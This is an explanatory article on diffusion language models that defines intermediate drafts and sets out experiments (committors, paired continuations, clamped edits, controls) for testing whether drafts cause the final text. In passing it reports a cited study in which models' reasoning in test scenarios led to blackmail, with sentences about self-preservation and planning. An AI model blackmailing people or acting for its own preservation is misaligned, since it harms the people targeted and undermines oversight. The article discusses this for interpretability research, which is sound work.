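# Testing whether diffusion language model drafts drive the final text by intervening on them

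## What a draft is in a diffusion language model

A diffusion language model writes a passage by refining all of it over many steps. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion model starts from pure noise. At each step, a neural network predicts the finished text at every position, and a program called the sampler uses some of those predictions to make the passage a little less noisy. In a masked diffusion language model, such as LLaDA or Dream, the noise consists of masks, blanks that each stand in for one token.

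Every step produces a partly finished passage, so anyone can stop the program and look at it. Sometimes the answer to a question appears while much of the passage is still blank. The early draft may not have produced that answer, because an early sign of a result isn't necessarily one of its causes. To find out, an experimenter has to change the draft and see whether the finished text changes with it. But people use the word "draft" for at least three different things, and the program's next step can use only some of them.

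### Training and sampling a masked model

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability t. The network receives the masked text and outputs, for each masked position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss sums the negative log probability of the true token over the masked positions and divides by t, so that texts with few masked tokens are not underweighted. This weighting makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, the quantity that language models generally minimise.

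Older masked language models such as BERT trained on much the same task, but at a fixed masking rate. LLaDA's training masks anywhere from a single token to nearly all of them, which is why the network can also start from a fully masked sequence. To make it answer prompts, Nie and colleagues trained it further on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the responses.

Generation starts from a canvas, a fixed row of output positions after the prompt, with a mask in every one. At each step the network predicts all the masked positions at once, and the sampler writes some of the predictions into the canvas. Let a be the visible fraction, the expected share of canvas positions that already hold a token (in LLaDA's notation, a = 1 − t). It rises from 0 to 1. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the rule for a step from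 a to a higher value a′. The sampler copies every visible token unchanged. It fills each masked position with probability

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

and draws the token from the network's prediction for that position. Otherwise the mask stays. Going from 0.5 to 0.6, the fill probability is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to derive the fraction of blanks that a step should fill from the process that masks a finished text. A token is visible with probability a′ at visible fraction a′, and with probability a at the noisier level a. Adding noise never unmasks a token, so the chance that a token is visible at a′ and masked at a is a′ − a. The chance that it is masked at a is 1 − a, so the step should fill (a′ − a)/(1 − a) of the blanks. With ten equal steps, that fraction is one tenth at the first step, one fifth at the sixth, one half at the ninth and one at the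 tenth, although the expected number of new words is the same each time.

Here is an invented run with six words and four steps. The prompt is a question about when the last train leaves. Each word counts as one token, and □ stands for a mask.

| Step | Visible fraction | Fill probability | Draft before the step | Most likely word at each blank, in order | Words the sampler writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
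| 1 | 0 → 0.25 | 1/4 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The, train, leaves, at, eight, today | train |
| 2 | 0.25 → 0.5 | 1/3 | □ train □ □ □ □ | The, leaves, at, eight, tonight | leaves, tonight |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 1/2 | □ train leaves □ □ tonight | The, at, nine | The, at |
| 4 | 0.75 → 1 | 1 | The train leaves at □ tonight | nine | nine |

The result is "The train leaves at nine tonight". The actual share of visible words varies around a because a is only the expected share. After the first step, for example, one word in six is visible, while a is a quarter. In the fifth position, "eight" was the leading guess twice but was never written to the canvas. "Nine" led at step 3, but the random draw left the position blank, and at step 4 the network predicted the word afresh from the five words around it.

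In step 3 the sampler drew "The" and "at" independently, each from its own distribution. That does no harm here, but it can cause errors when two blanks depend on each other. For example, a two-word city name can come out as "Los York". In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the bad text that masked models produce in few steps to this independence. The error is small when each step changes a few positions and severe when each step has to fill many.

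The word "remask" in the LLaDA paper can mislead. Nie and colleagues describe the same rule this way: the program predicts every blank, then "remasks" a share of the predictions, discarding guesses it has just made. In the experiments on drafts, remasking usually means turning a word written in an earlier step back into a blank, which the plain sampler never does. In a plain masked model, filling a position commits it, meaning that its token becomes visible and stays fixed.

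In practice, samplers seldom choose at random which predictions to keep. LLaDA's low-confidence variant keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) study another common rule in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*. It fills every blank whose top prediction has a probability of at least 0.9 or, if there is none, the single most confident blank. Neither rule changes tokens that are already visible, but both affect which of the network's predictions enter the text.

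### Three things that go by the name of draft

In the plainest sense, a draft is the visible tokens together with the pattern of blanks. The next step reads all of it, and in a plain masked model it reads nothing else except the prompt. Nie and colleagues point out that the network doesn't need a time input to track how far along the process is, since the best prediction for a blank depends only on the visible tokens. Sahoo and colleagues use this to speed up sampling. If a step fills no blanks, the draft is unchanged, so a network without a time input would return the same predictions and the program can skip the next call. They report that sampling ran twice as fast.

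At each step, a diffusion language model's predictions depend heavily on the visible words. Yu and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens in 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced some of the remaining tokens with random ones, and counted how many masked tokens the model still predicted correctly. LLaDA's accuracy was about 12% when half of the visible tokens were replaced, compared with 65.1% on clean text at the same masking rate. The test covered a single prediction rather than a whole generation, so it doesn't show how a wrong word affects the finished passage.

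People also call the network's guesses at the blanks a draft. Putting the leading guess into each blank yields a complete passage at every step, including the first. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) defines the state as a string of tokens and masks, and separately defines the "provisional prediction" as something the network computes from that state. Where the sampler fills a blank, the prediction supplies the word and is a direct cause of the final text. Where it leaves the blank, it discards the prediction. The network then has to infer that position again at the next step with only a mask there, as Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026) explain in *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*.

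Suppose someone reads "nine" from the guesses at step 3 of the train example, one step before it appears on the canvas. If they changed that guess to "eight" while the sampler still wrote "The" and "at", step 4 would come out exactly as before. The guess at step 3 correctly predicted the word at step 4 because both were based on the same visible words, "train", "leaves" and "tonight". An answer read at a blank shows what the network infers from the prompt and the visible words, and it can do so accurately without itself affecting later steps.

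Discarded guesses can affect the text in one way, under some samplers. The coin-flipping rule chooses which blanks to fill without using the guesses, so the effect doesn't arise there. A confidence rule compares the guesses and fills the blanks with the more confident ones first. Makarov and colleagues show a run on a grade-school arithmetic problem in which the sampler wrote "miles" at the first step and the "15" to its left only later. The effect on the result can be large. On GSM8K, a set of such problems, a 3-billion-parameter model working in blocks of 256 positions solved 54.5% under the usual confidence rule and 88.1% when the sampler wrote only from the leftmost blank onwards. Nearly all of the damage in that model came from the token that marks the end of the answer. The sampler wrote it too early, and the rest of the solution had to fit into the space before it. Still, the next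 step receives only the written tokens and the remaining blanks, with no record of the word or score guessed for a position that stayed blank.

Some models do keep a record between steps, and in these models "draft" has its remaining meaning, the probability vectors that one step passes to the next. This technique, called self-conditioning, comes from *Analog Bits* (2022), which applied diffusion to images and captions written as strings of bits. Chen, Zhang and Hinton noted that ordinary diffusion samplers discard the network's estimate of the finished output after using it. They gave the network that estimate as a second input at the next step. A training example has no previous step, so half of the time the second input is all zeros. The other half, the program runs the network once with zeros and feeds the output into a second run, without letting the training signal flow back through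 the first. Training takes less than 25% longer, and sampling takes almost no extra computation because the estimate is already available.

Cardei and colleagues added the same mechanism to masked models that others had already trained. At each step, the network takes as input the canvas and the previous step's full vector of probabilities for each position. They always included the vector during training, which worked better than leaving it out half of the time. The generative perplexity of the model's text, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, fell from 42.89 to 23.72.

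In the train example, self-conditioning would give step 4 a blank at the fifth position along with the previous guess, a vector that puts, say, 0.5 on "nine" and 0.3 on "eight". Swapping those two numbers could now change the finished sentence, but this has to be measured, since an input can have little effect on a network's output.

We have some reason to expect the vectors to affect the final text. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports that they let each blank use the model's current estimates for its neighbours, which a mask hides, and that removing self-conditioning raised perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0 with half of the tokens masked. The increase is large, but an average over many texts can't show that a particular early guess influenced a particular answer.

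### Uniform-noise and continuous models

Masking is one of three main families of text diffusion. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists it with uniform and continuous diffusion, and uses "state" for what a step works on in all three. The shared term is useful because a draft looks quite different in the other two families.

Uniform-noise models are trained on text in which each token is kept with some probability and otherwise replaced by a random one from the vocabulary, rather than by a blank. As *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, no marker shows which positions have been corrupted, and a corrupted position can even draw its original word again. Generation begins with random tokens, and at every step each position may keep its token or change to any other. *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) attributes these models' ability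 to correct themselves to this freedom, but also reports that some of them fail to keep tokens that were already right. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists worse perplexity than masked models as a drawback, though in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) the gap shrank as the models grew. Drafts are hard to read because every position holds a word from the start, so a word seen halfway through may be settled or may be left-over noise. However, the sampler can overwrite any word that an experimenter plants, so the survival of a planted word is more informative here than in a masked model, where the sampler copies it regardless.

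Continuous models have no tokens on the canvas until the end. RePlaid, the model in Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, represents each token as a list of 16 numbers and adds Gaussian noise to them. At each step the network outputs a probability for every token at every position. The sampler averages the tokens' number lists, weighted by those probabilities, and blends the result into the current state with some fresh noise. A half-formed guess therefore always passes into the next step in diluted form. Such a draft can be read by turning the numbers into words, but the words are again a readout, and the next step receives the numbers. Continuous models do not need a special kind of network. Yu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA for 1,000 more steps on noisy mixtures in place of masks, and the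 resulting model makes no hard choice of token before the final step.

RePlaid uses self-conditioning as well as blending, and Yang and colleagues report a comparison that helps with the question left over from *PreDiff-LM*. On a standard web-text corpus, the model reached a perplexity of 22.1 with the previous estimate as an extra input. Perplexity rose to about 24.1 when they switched that input off after training, while a model trained without it scored 23.6. So part of the loss comes from removing an input the trained network had learned to use. That part is modest, perhaps because the blended state already carries much of the same information.

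### What the whole state settles

All these samplers share a feature that mathematicians call the Markov property: given the current state, the earlier states have no further influence on what comes next. As a formula,

P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | current state).

*Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) states this property as an assumption about masked decoding for a given prompt, and adds that any extra history a sampler uses can be counted as part of the state. Counting that history makes the property hold widely, and it also gives a way to list what belongs to a draft. In a plain masked model, the state is the canvas. With self-conditioning, the state is the canvas plus the vectors, because two runs with identical words and blanks may carry different vectors and continue differently.

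Suppose we copy the draft "□ train leaves □ □ tonight" from one run of a plain masked diffusion model into a fresh run at the same step, with the same prompt. The possible final texts and their probabilities will be exactly the same as in the original run. It doesn't matter in what order the three words arrived, whether the model or an experimenter wrote them, or that "eight" was once the most likely word at the fifth position.

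If "the draft" means the whole state, then it is therefore trivially true that the draft drives the final text. The state, the prompt and the remaining random draws together fix everything that happens afterwards. This would be true even of a model whose early drafts were gibberish, so there is nothing for an experiment to test. The Markov property doesn't determine which parts of the state affect the later text. In the example, "nine" may depend on "tonight", on "train", on both, or on none of the surrounding words. The property also doesn't determine when differences between finished texts arise. Every run of a given prompt starts from the same blank canvas, so these differences must come from the random draws, and they can arise early or late in the run.

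Nguyen gives the example of a masked model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To find which stage of the process was most responsible for Paris rather than another capital, Nguyen suggests disturbing a stage and measuring how the probability of the final output changes. But this example makes it hard to credit the draft, because the sampler never changes the prompt and the network reads it again at every step. If "France" is enough to produce "Paris" from a blank canvas, the prompt might produce "Paris" again a step later even if the draft did not already contain it.

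## How to test whether a draft drives the final text

To find out whether a draft helps to produce "Paris", an experimenter has to alter the draft and let the model finish. The experiment has the same outline for every kind of diffusion model:

1. Run the model to a chosen step and save the whole state: the canvas, the step number and anything else that the next step reads, such as probability vectors.
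2. Copy the state and change one thing in the copy.
3. Let the same sampler finish both versions.
4. Repeat with fresh random draws and compare the finished texts.

The two completions form a paired continuation. They share the prompt, the network, the sampler and every step before the change, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. A single pair shows little, because random sampling can make even two completions of the same unaltered draft differ.

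### The committor

To compare two drafts, the experimenter needs a number for each. Zhou and colleagues use the committor, a term from the physics of rare events. Choose a property of the finished text, such as a correct answer. The committor q(x) is the probability that a run continued from draft x ends with that property:

q(x) = P(the finished text has the property | the current draft is x).

They also state an identity that makes q the right quantity for this experiment. If do(draft = x′) means that someone sets the draft to x′ by hand, then

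P(the finished text has the property | do(draft = x′)) = q(x′).

In most sciences, observing a condition and imposing it give different results. Patients who choose a treatment may be healthier to begin with, so their recovery rate can overstate the treatment's effect. The Markov property removes this problem for drafts, because the probabilities of the possible final texts depend only on the current draft, not on whether the model or an experimenter wrote it.

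The identity applies to whole drafts. It doesn't justify comparing ordinary runs whose drafts contain a particular word with ordinary runs whose drafts lack it, because those drafts usually differ in other words too. The effect of changing a single word in a draft x is q(x′) − q(x), where x′ is a copy of x with only that word changed.

Experimenters estimate q by continuing the same draft many times and counting successes. With 100 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, so detecting small effects takes many continuations. If the sampler always takes the most likely token, each draft has only one continuation, so q is either 0 or 1. Experimenters then have to average over many prompts.

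The value of q also depends on the sampler that finishes the text. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a text that must contain exactly one of two words, X and Y. A sampler that fills one blank at a time can write X and then condition on it to avoid Y, while a sampler that fills both blanks at once may write both words. The same draft has a different q under each sampler. In their experiments, they compare continuations with and without guidance to define the commitment horizon, the point from which guidance can stop with little loss.

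### Crediting a word or a step

An experimenter can attribute an answer such as "Paris" to particular words in a draft or to the step at which the run settled on that answer, and each claim needs its own experiment. Nguyen uses the term "state-level attribution" for explaining a single intermediate state by the prompt and the states before it. In a plain masked model, only the latest of those earlier states matters because of the Markov property, so the experimenter can edit the words in that draft and watch what the next step writes.

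The suggestion of disturbing a stage belongs to what Nguyen calls "denoising-stage attribution", which explains the finished output by the steps that led to it. As a formula, a step's importance is

log P(output | prompt) − log P(output | prompt, step disturbed).

To test whether a step drives the final text, the experimenter has to remove the step or alter its noise schedule, then run the process to the end. Nguyen points out that editing a word does not test this. Nguyen proposes the test but does not run it, and all the experiments in the paper use a gradient method.

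The committor offers another way to divide the credit among steps. Zhou and colleagues show that, without guidance, the average of q over the possible next drafts equals q for the current draft. A run can get luckier or unluckier at each step, but on average it does neither. By the last step q has become 0 or 1. If q₀ is its value for the blank canvas, the variances that the steps contribute add up, on average, to

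q₀(1 − q₀).

Suppose a prompt asks for any European capital and half of all runs end with Paris. Then q₀ is 0.5 and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one step moves q from 0.5 to 0.9 in half of the runs and to 0.1 in the other half, it contributes 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total. "The capital of France is" is a poor prompt for testing drafts because q₀ is close to 1 and the total is close to zero.

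### Persistence, spread and repair

The committor measures whether an edit changed the outcome. Three further rates describe what happened to the edit on the way:

- **Persistence** is the share of edited runs in which the new token is still in place at the end.
- **Repair** is the share in which the model restores the original token or an equivalent.
- **Spread** is the average share of the other positions whose final token differs from the one in the paired continuation.

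Persistence and repair need not add up to 100%, because the model can also replace the edit with some third word.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "Sam buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" Halfway through the run, the canvas contains "4 boxes of 6 pens make 24 pens", followed by blanks. The correct answer is 19. The targeted edit changes "24" to "26", which would lead to 21 if the rest of the solution relied on it. The neutral edit changes "make" to "give". The sampler can remask visible words, so it can undo either edit. The experimenter runs 200 continuations of each version.

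| Result | No edit | Neutral edit | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is 19 | 90% | 88% | 48% |
| Answer is 21 | 1% | 1% | 42% |
| Another answer | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Persistence | – | 85% | 50% |
| Repair | – | 10% | 45% |
| Spread | – | 4% | 18% |

For the property "the answer is 19", q is about 0.88 after the neutral edit and 0.48 after the targeted one, a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 4. The rise in answers of 21 is more informative than the fall in answers of 19, because any damage to a draft can make a model fail. An edit that only damaged the draft would have produced a range of wrong answers, but nearly all the runs that the targeted edit moved away from 19 ended in 21, the number that follows from "26".

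A fair comparison includes every edited run, whether or not the edit survived. Suppose that, of the 100 targeted runs in which "26" survived, 82 ended in 21. That would not mean that leaving "26" in place produces 21 in 82% of runs, because the runs in which it survived may be unusual. A run that was already heading for a wrong calculation may be less likely to repair the edit.

### Controls

The experimenter should first save a draft, reload it without changes and continue the run. With the same random draws, the finished text should match the original exactly. If it doesn't, the program has failed to restore part of the state, and the paired comparisons will mix the effect of that fault with the effect of the edit. Small faults of this kind do occur, and Zhou and colleagues had to rerun all the outcome comparisons in one experiment after correcting an artifact in how they matched lengths.

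The neutral edit should differ from the targeted one only in meaning. It should change a word in a similar position that the sampler wrote at about the same time and with about the same confidence. Otherwise, a large effect may only show that early words matter more than late ones, or that the model was unsure of one of the edited words. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to delays by comparing the effect of delaying an answer token with that of delaying a reasoning token that would have appeared at nearly the same step.

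Using the same random numbers for both continuations reduces the noise. The program can fix in advance the number that each position will use at each step. The two texts then stay identical outside the edit until the edit changes a prediction enough to change which word is drawn. Sharing the numbers doesn't alter q for either draft, but it does affect the measured spread, because two continuations with separate draws would differ in many words even without an edit.

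Experimenters should also repeat the test at several steps, because an effect measured at one step may be absent at the next. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an example from a different kind of intervention, which changes a fact stored in the network's weights. Among two-token answers for which the change worked when both positions were blank, revealing the correct first token made the model's top guess for the second wrong in 33.1% of cases.

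It is just as important to compare these results with runs that start from a blank, all-masked canvas. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) recommends a similar control for studies of written reasoning in autoregressive models, which is to measure how often the model answers correctly from the question alone. If it does as well without the reasoning, then an answer that stays the same when the reasoning is damaged doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning. If the model in the pens example reached 19 in 89% of runs from a blank canvas, the draft would have added almost nothing to its chance of reaching 19, although a wrong word in the draft could still lower that chance.

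When a test finds no effect, the experimenter needs to show that it could have detected one. One way is to include an edit that should change the answer, such as replacing "gives away 5 pens" with "gives away 8 pens" in the prompt, and check that the answer changes to match. If even this edit has no measurable effect, the set-up is probably at fault.

### Drafts that the model would never write

A plain masked model has had little exposure to wrong words. Its training noise only masks tokens, as *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes, so every visible word in training is correct. In use, its input can include its own mistakes, but these tend to be plausible in context, while a word inserted by an experimenter may be very strange.

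The recovery identity still correctly gives the chance of success after an edit that produces a strange draft, but if ordinary runs never reach such a draft, we may learn little about them from that number. Experiments on activations inside networks have a similar problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common ways of altering activations and found that the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural ones are from each other. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that it can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses and still produce the behaviour the experimenter expected.

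Unnatural edits can also make an influence look too small. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of autoregressive models in scenarios where the model could commit blackmail. They inserted sentences that expressed, for instance, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, which the researchers selected from many samples for their meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

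The same approach would work on a draft. The experimenter can remask the position and resample it until the model writes "26", instead of typing "26" over "24". The number of attempts also shows how unusual the edited draft is. If "26" appears once in 10,000 attempts, a mistake of that kind rarely affects ordinary runs, even if it strongly affects the text when it occurs.

### Where the answer can come from instead

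In the pens example, the model can work out "24" again from "4 boxes of 6 pens", which appears in both the draft and the prompt. If an edit to "24" had no effect, the network might have relied on those other copies of the information. This redundancy can completely hide a word's influence. If either of two words is enough to produce an answer, changing one alone does nothing, but changing both has a large effect.

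Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found apparent redundancy in autoregressive models. They changed one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Numerical errors carried through to the answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school problems and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. On the easy problems, the model seems able to reach the answer from the question, whatever the written step contains. Testing drafts only on easy questions would therefore make them look less important than they are.

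To deal with redundancy, experimenters can edit every copy of a fact at once. They can also edit a detail the prompt leaves open, such as a story character's name. The model invents that name during the run, so later mentions can't come from the prompt.

Another mistake is to grade the word that the experimenter changed. Suppose the draft of a plain masked model already contains the answer, 19, and the experimenter changes it to 21. The finished text will contain 21 every time, because the sampler copies visible words. This would happen even if the draft had no effect on the network's predictions. The experimenter has to measure the outcome at other positions, which were blank at the time of the edit or which the sampler is free to change.

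Garcia found a less obvious version of this problem in published tests of written reasoning. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the model copying a stated answer, not from its dependence on the final steps of the reasoning.

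In another test, Garcia put a wrong final line after correct reasoning. The accuracy of several 7-billion-parameter models fell to zero or near zero, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line in only about 1% of cases. Garcia's models are autoregressive and read a finished solution, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to drafts. The confound could still easily arise in drafts, because a diffusion model can write the answer line while much of the reasoning before it is still blank. Edits to the answer line and edits to a calculation step should therefore count as separate tests.

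### Telling repair from irrelevance

If editing a word in the draft leaves the answer unchanged, the rest of the text may not depend on that word, or it may depend on it heavily but the model restores the original word before the edit can affect anything else. The answer rate alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

Jia and Mu used a language model to sort continuations with the correct answer into "silent bypass", where the tested model ignored the error, and "self-correction", where it noticed the error and fixed it. Depending on its instructions, the sorting model labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of these continuations as bypass. The share of continuations in which the error reached the answer did not depend on those instructions. With a diffusion model, a program can make part of this judgment by recording whether the original token returned to its position and at which step. Equivalent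 corrections are harder to detect, since the model may leave "26" in place and write "that is, 4 × 6 = 24" elsewhere.

Macar and colleagues dealt with reappearing ideas by removing them repeatedly. They resampled a sentence, checked whether its content returned later in the reasoning and, if it did, resampled again. They then measured the effect only in runs where the content did not return. All the kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario had looked about equally important after a single removal. After repeated removal, sentences that formed a plan looked more important than the rest, while sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts and had almost no effect. The runs in which an idea never returns are a selected group, though, and they may already have been heading toward a different outcome.

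Diffusion samplers allow a more direct test, in which the experimenter clamps the edit, holding it fixed for all the remaining steps so that the sampler can't undo it. In the pens example, suppose two more invented models both restore "24" in 94% of runs when the edit isn't clamped, and the answer is 19 in 87%. When the experimenter clamps "26", the first model's share of 19s falls to 30% and most runs end in 21. Its solution depended on the word, but the sampler had hidden this by restoring "24". In the second model, 86% of runs still end in 19, so the answer doesn't depend on that word as long as the rest of the draft and the prompt are intact.

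A clamp doesn't rule out redundancy, because the network can still use other copies of the information, including any it writes later. It also keeps a wrong word in the draft for longer than an ordinary run might, which takes the model further from the drafts it normally produces. The neutral edit therefore needs a clamp too, and the effect to measure is the difference between the two clamped versions. In a plain masked model, every edit is already a clamp, so persistence is always 100% and the original word can return only in another position.

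### Readable drafts without an intervention

In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde proposed two tests for LLaDA-8B, one that reads its intermediate states and one that changes them, but ran only the first. The model answered GSM8K problems in 64 steps, and at each step they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether the final answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy averaged 63.9% over the first half of the steps and peaked at 83.5% at the final step.

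The early figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Aggarwal and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 50%, but the model solved only 39.7% of the problems, so a classifier that always predicted failure would score about 60% unless they balanced the examples. They also trained probes to predict the numerical answer, and these did worse at every step than guessing the average. The successful probe may therefore have detected only how hard a problem was, which the network can infer from the prompt, and not an answer in the draft.

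Even if a probe recovers an answer, the model may not have decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied autoregressive models that weighed several candidate answers in writing. On puzzles that one model eventually solved, a probe applied just before the model named a wrong candidate recovered that candidate in 96.6% of cases and the final answer in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. With another model and task, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate about to be named. Han and colleagues conclude that an intervention with a validated method is needed to tell whether a model has decided, and report that their own interventions failed their checks.

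Aggarwal and colleagues left for future work a test in which they would alter an intermediate state, for example by changing a partial calculation, and record whether the change influenced the output or later steps overwrote it. They would take a lack of effect as a sign that this part of the run was redundant or not causal. By that rule, an edit that later steps repaired could count as irrelevant, although they warn against mistaking robustness for causal irrelevance. Clamping the edit, so that later steps can't overwrite it, would address this problem.

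Experimenters would also have to decide what to alter. Plain LLaDA discards the network's activations after each step, so changing them can affect later steps only through the words the sampler writes at that step. The study also covers a faster variant that stores activations and reuses them. Those stored values are part of the state, so experimenters would have to save and restore them as well.

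Aggarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the faster variant largely preserves the causal relationship between intermediate states and final answers. Their evidence is that its probes were nearly as accurate on average (66.8% compared with 68.5%). Two models could have equally accurate probes even if the drafts influenced the answers in only one of them.

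## Why an edited word stays in a masked model's draft

An edit to a plain masked model's draft always survives, because the sampler copies every visible word, however absurd. Its survival therefore doesn't mean that the model gives the word a high probability or would have written it anyway. The sampler copies visible words because of the noise used to train the model.

### Where the copying rule comes from

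Each sampling step reverses a little of the masking. To do this correctly at a position that shows the word v, the sampler needs the probability that v is the original word there. Let p be the probability of v at that position given the prompt and the rest of the draft, ignoring the word that is actually there. At visible fraction a, v can have become visible in two ways. Either the original word was v and the noise left it alone, which has probability ap, or the noise wrote v over another word, which has probability zero because masking noise writes nothing but masks. Bayes' rule then gives

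P(v is the original word | v is visible) = ap / (ap + 0) = 1.

Adding noise never turns a mask back into a word, so a word visible in a noisy draft must also have been visible in every cleaner version of it. The exact reverse step therefore copies the word with probability 1. Because p cancels out, this holds for a word with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in its context as well as for a likely one.

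Nie and colleagues give the rule that visible tokens stay unchanged as the first case of their reverse process. Sahoo and colleagues call it "carry-over unmasking" and build it into the model by overwriting the network's output at each visible position with a copy of the input.

The derivation assumes that masking is the only change made to a text, so an experimenter who types over a word breaks that assumption. Suppose someone takes the sentence "The train leaves at nine tonight", masks a few words and changes "tonight" to "purple". Sahoo and colleagues also give a general formula for the reverse step, which covers other kinds of noise and takes the original text as an input. Given this draft and the original sentence, the formula divides zero by zero, because masking can't turn "tonight" into "purple". The sampler keeps "purple" because the program only checks whether a position holds a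 mask, and the theory provides no justification for keeping it.

### What the network learns about visible words

The training loss counts only the masked positions. Sahoo and colleagues write theirs as a sum over all tokens, but a visible token adds nothing because it is copied with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises what the network outputs at a visible position.

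Because every visible word in training is correct, the network never learns to discount one when it fills the blanks around it. In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that visible words are correct problematic, because a model in use writes its first words with very little context and can't change them when later words show they are wrong.

A plain masked model's output at visible positions is untrained, so the probability it gives an edited word at that word's own position may not show how well the edit fits. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) added a loss at corrupted visible tokens, and the network's probability for the wrong token then fell sharply. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) also extends the loss to visible tokens, both wrong and correct, so that the network learns when to change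 a word and when to keep it.

A plain masked model can still supply a trained estimate of a word's probability if the experimenter masks that word's position and reads the prediction for the blank. *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction method that defines a word's quality as its probability given the draft with that word masked. In the pens example, the network might give "26" a probability of one in a thousand when the position is blank, but if "26" is already visible, the sampler will still copy it through to the final text.

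Persistence in a plain masked model is therefore useless as evidence about what the model "planned", because an edit survives whether the rest of the text depends on it, is unaffected by it or makes no sense with it. A repair rate of zero at the edited position is equally uninformative. The model's own words persist in the same way, so if an early answer is still there at the end, that doesn't show that later steps confirmed it.

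### Why "low-confidence remasking" doesn't undo edits

Despite its name, LLaDA's low-confidence remasking discards only fresh guesses, so an edit that survives it hasn't passed a test of any kind.

In Nie and colleagues' pseudocode, each step gives every position a confidence score. For a blank, the score is the network's probability for its top guess. For a visible word, the score is always 1, regardless of the network's prediction. The program then masks the positions with the lowest scores, leaving as many blanks as the schedule requires. A new guess with a probability of 0.97 may therefore be masked again, while "26", typed in by hand, stays because its score is 1.

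Fomenko and colleagues describe Dream's remasking as typically having the same limit. Research papers don't always make this limit clear. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the LLaDA paper among examples of remasking that serves to "revise previous mistakes", but its comparison of methods lists Sahoo and colleagues' masked model, which follows the same copying rule, as having no self-correction.

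Some samplers re-mask words from earlier steps, but an experimenter has to choose one deliberately. Before interpreting a persistence rate, it's worth checking in the code whether the sampler could have removed the edit.

### Replacing a required keyword

Since the model can't revise the edited position, the experimenter has to look at the others. Zhou and colleagues did this with prompts that require the text to contain certain keywords. They took one successful run for each of 100 prompts and picked a required single-token keyword that was already visible. Halfway through the run, they replaced the keyword with a competing word in one arm and turned it back into a mask in the other.

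They finished each altered draft twice, once with guidance and once without. Guidance pushes every step's predictions towards what the prompt asks for. The sampler always took the most likely token, so the percentages below are shares of prompts.

| Change to the keyword | Guidance for the rest of the run | Keyword back in its original position | Keyword anywhere in the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
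| Replaced | On | 0% | 96% |
| Replaced | Off | 0% | 92% |
| Masked again | On | 71% | 98% |
| Masked again | Off | 73% | 97% |

The copying rule produces the zeros. In every run in which Zhou and colleagues inserted the competing word, it was still in place at the end. But the model nearly always wrote the keyword at another position, typically about five words away.

Some texts would have contained the keyword twice even without the edit, so Zhou and colleagues looked separately at the 68 prompts whose unedited text contained it exactly once. After the replacement, the keyword still appeared in 64 of these texts (94%) with guidance and 60 (88%) without. The few failures all came from this group, but even here the model usually placed the word elsewhere in the text.

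Zhou and colleagues conclude that the run's success doesn't depend on any single written token, and the numbers support this. A visible keyword guarantees success because the sampler will copy it, but it isn't necessary, since the model can usually write the keyword again. They also conclude that this ability comes mainly from the model's ordinary predictions, because switching guidance off made little difference.

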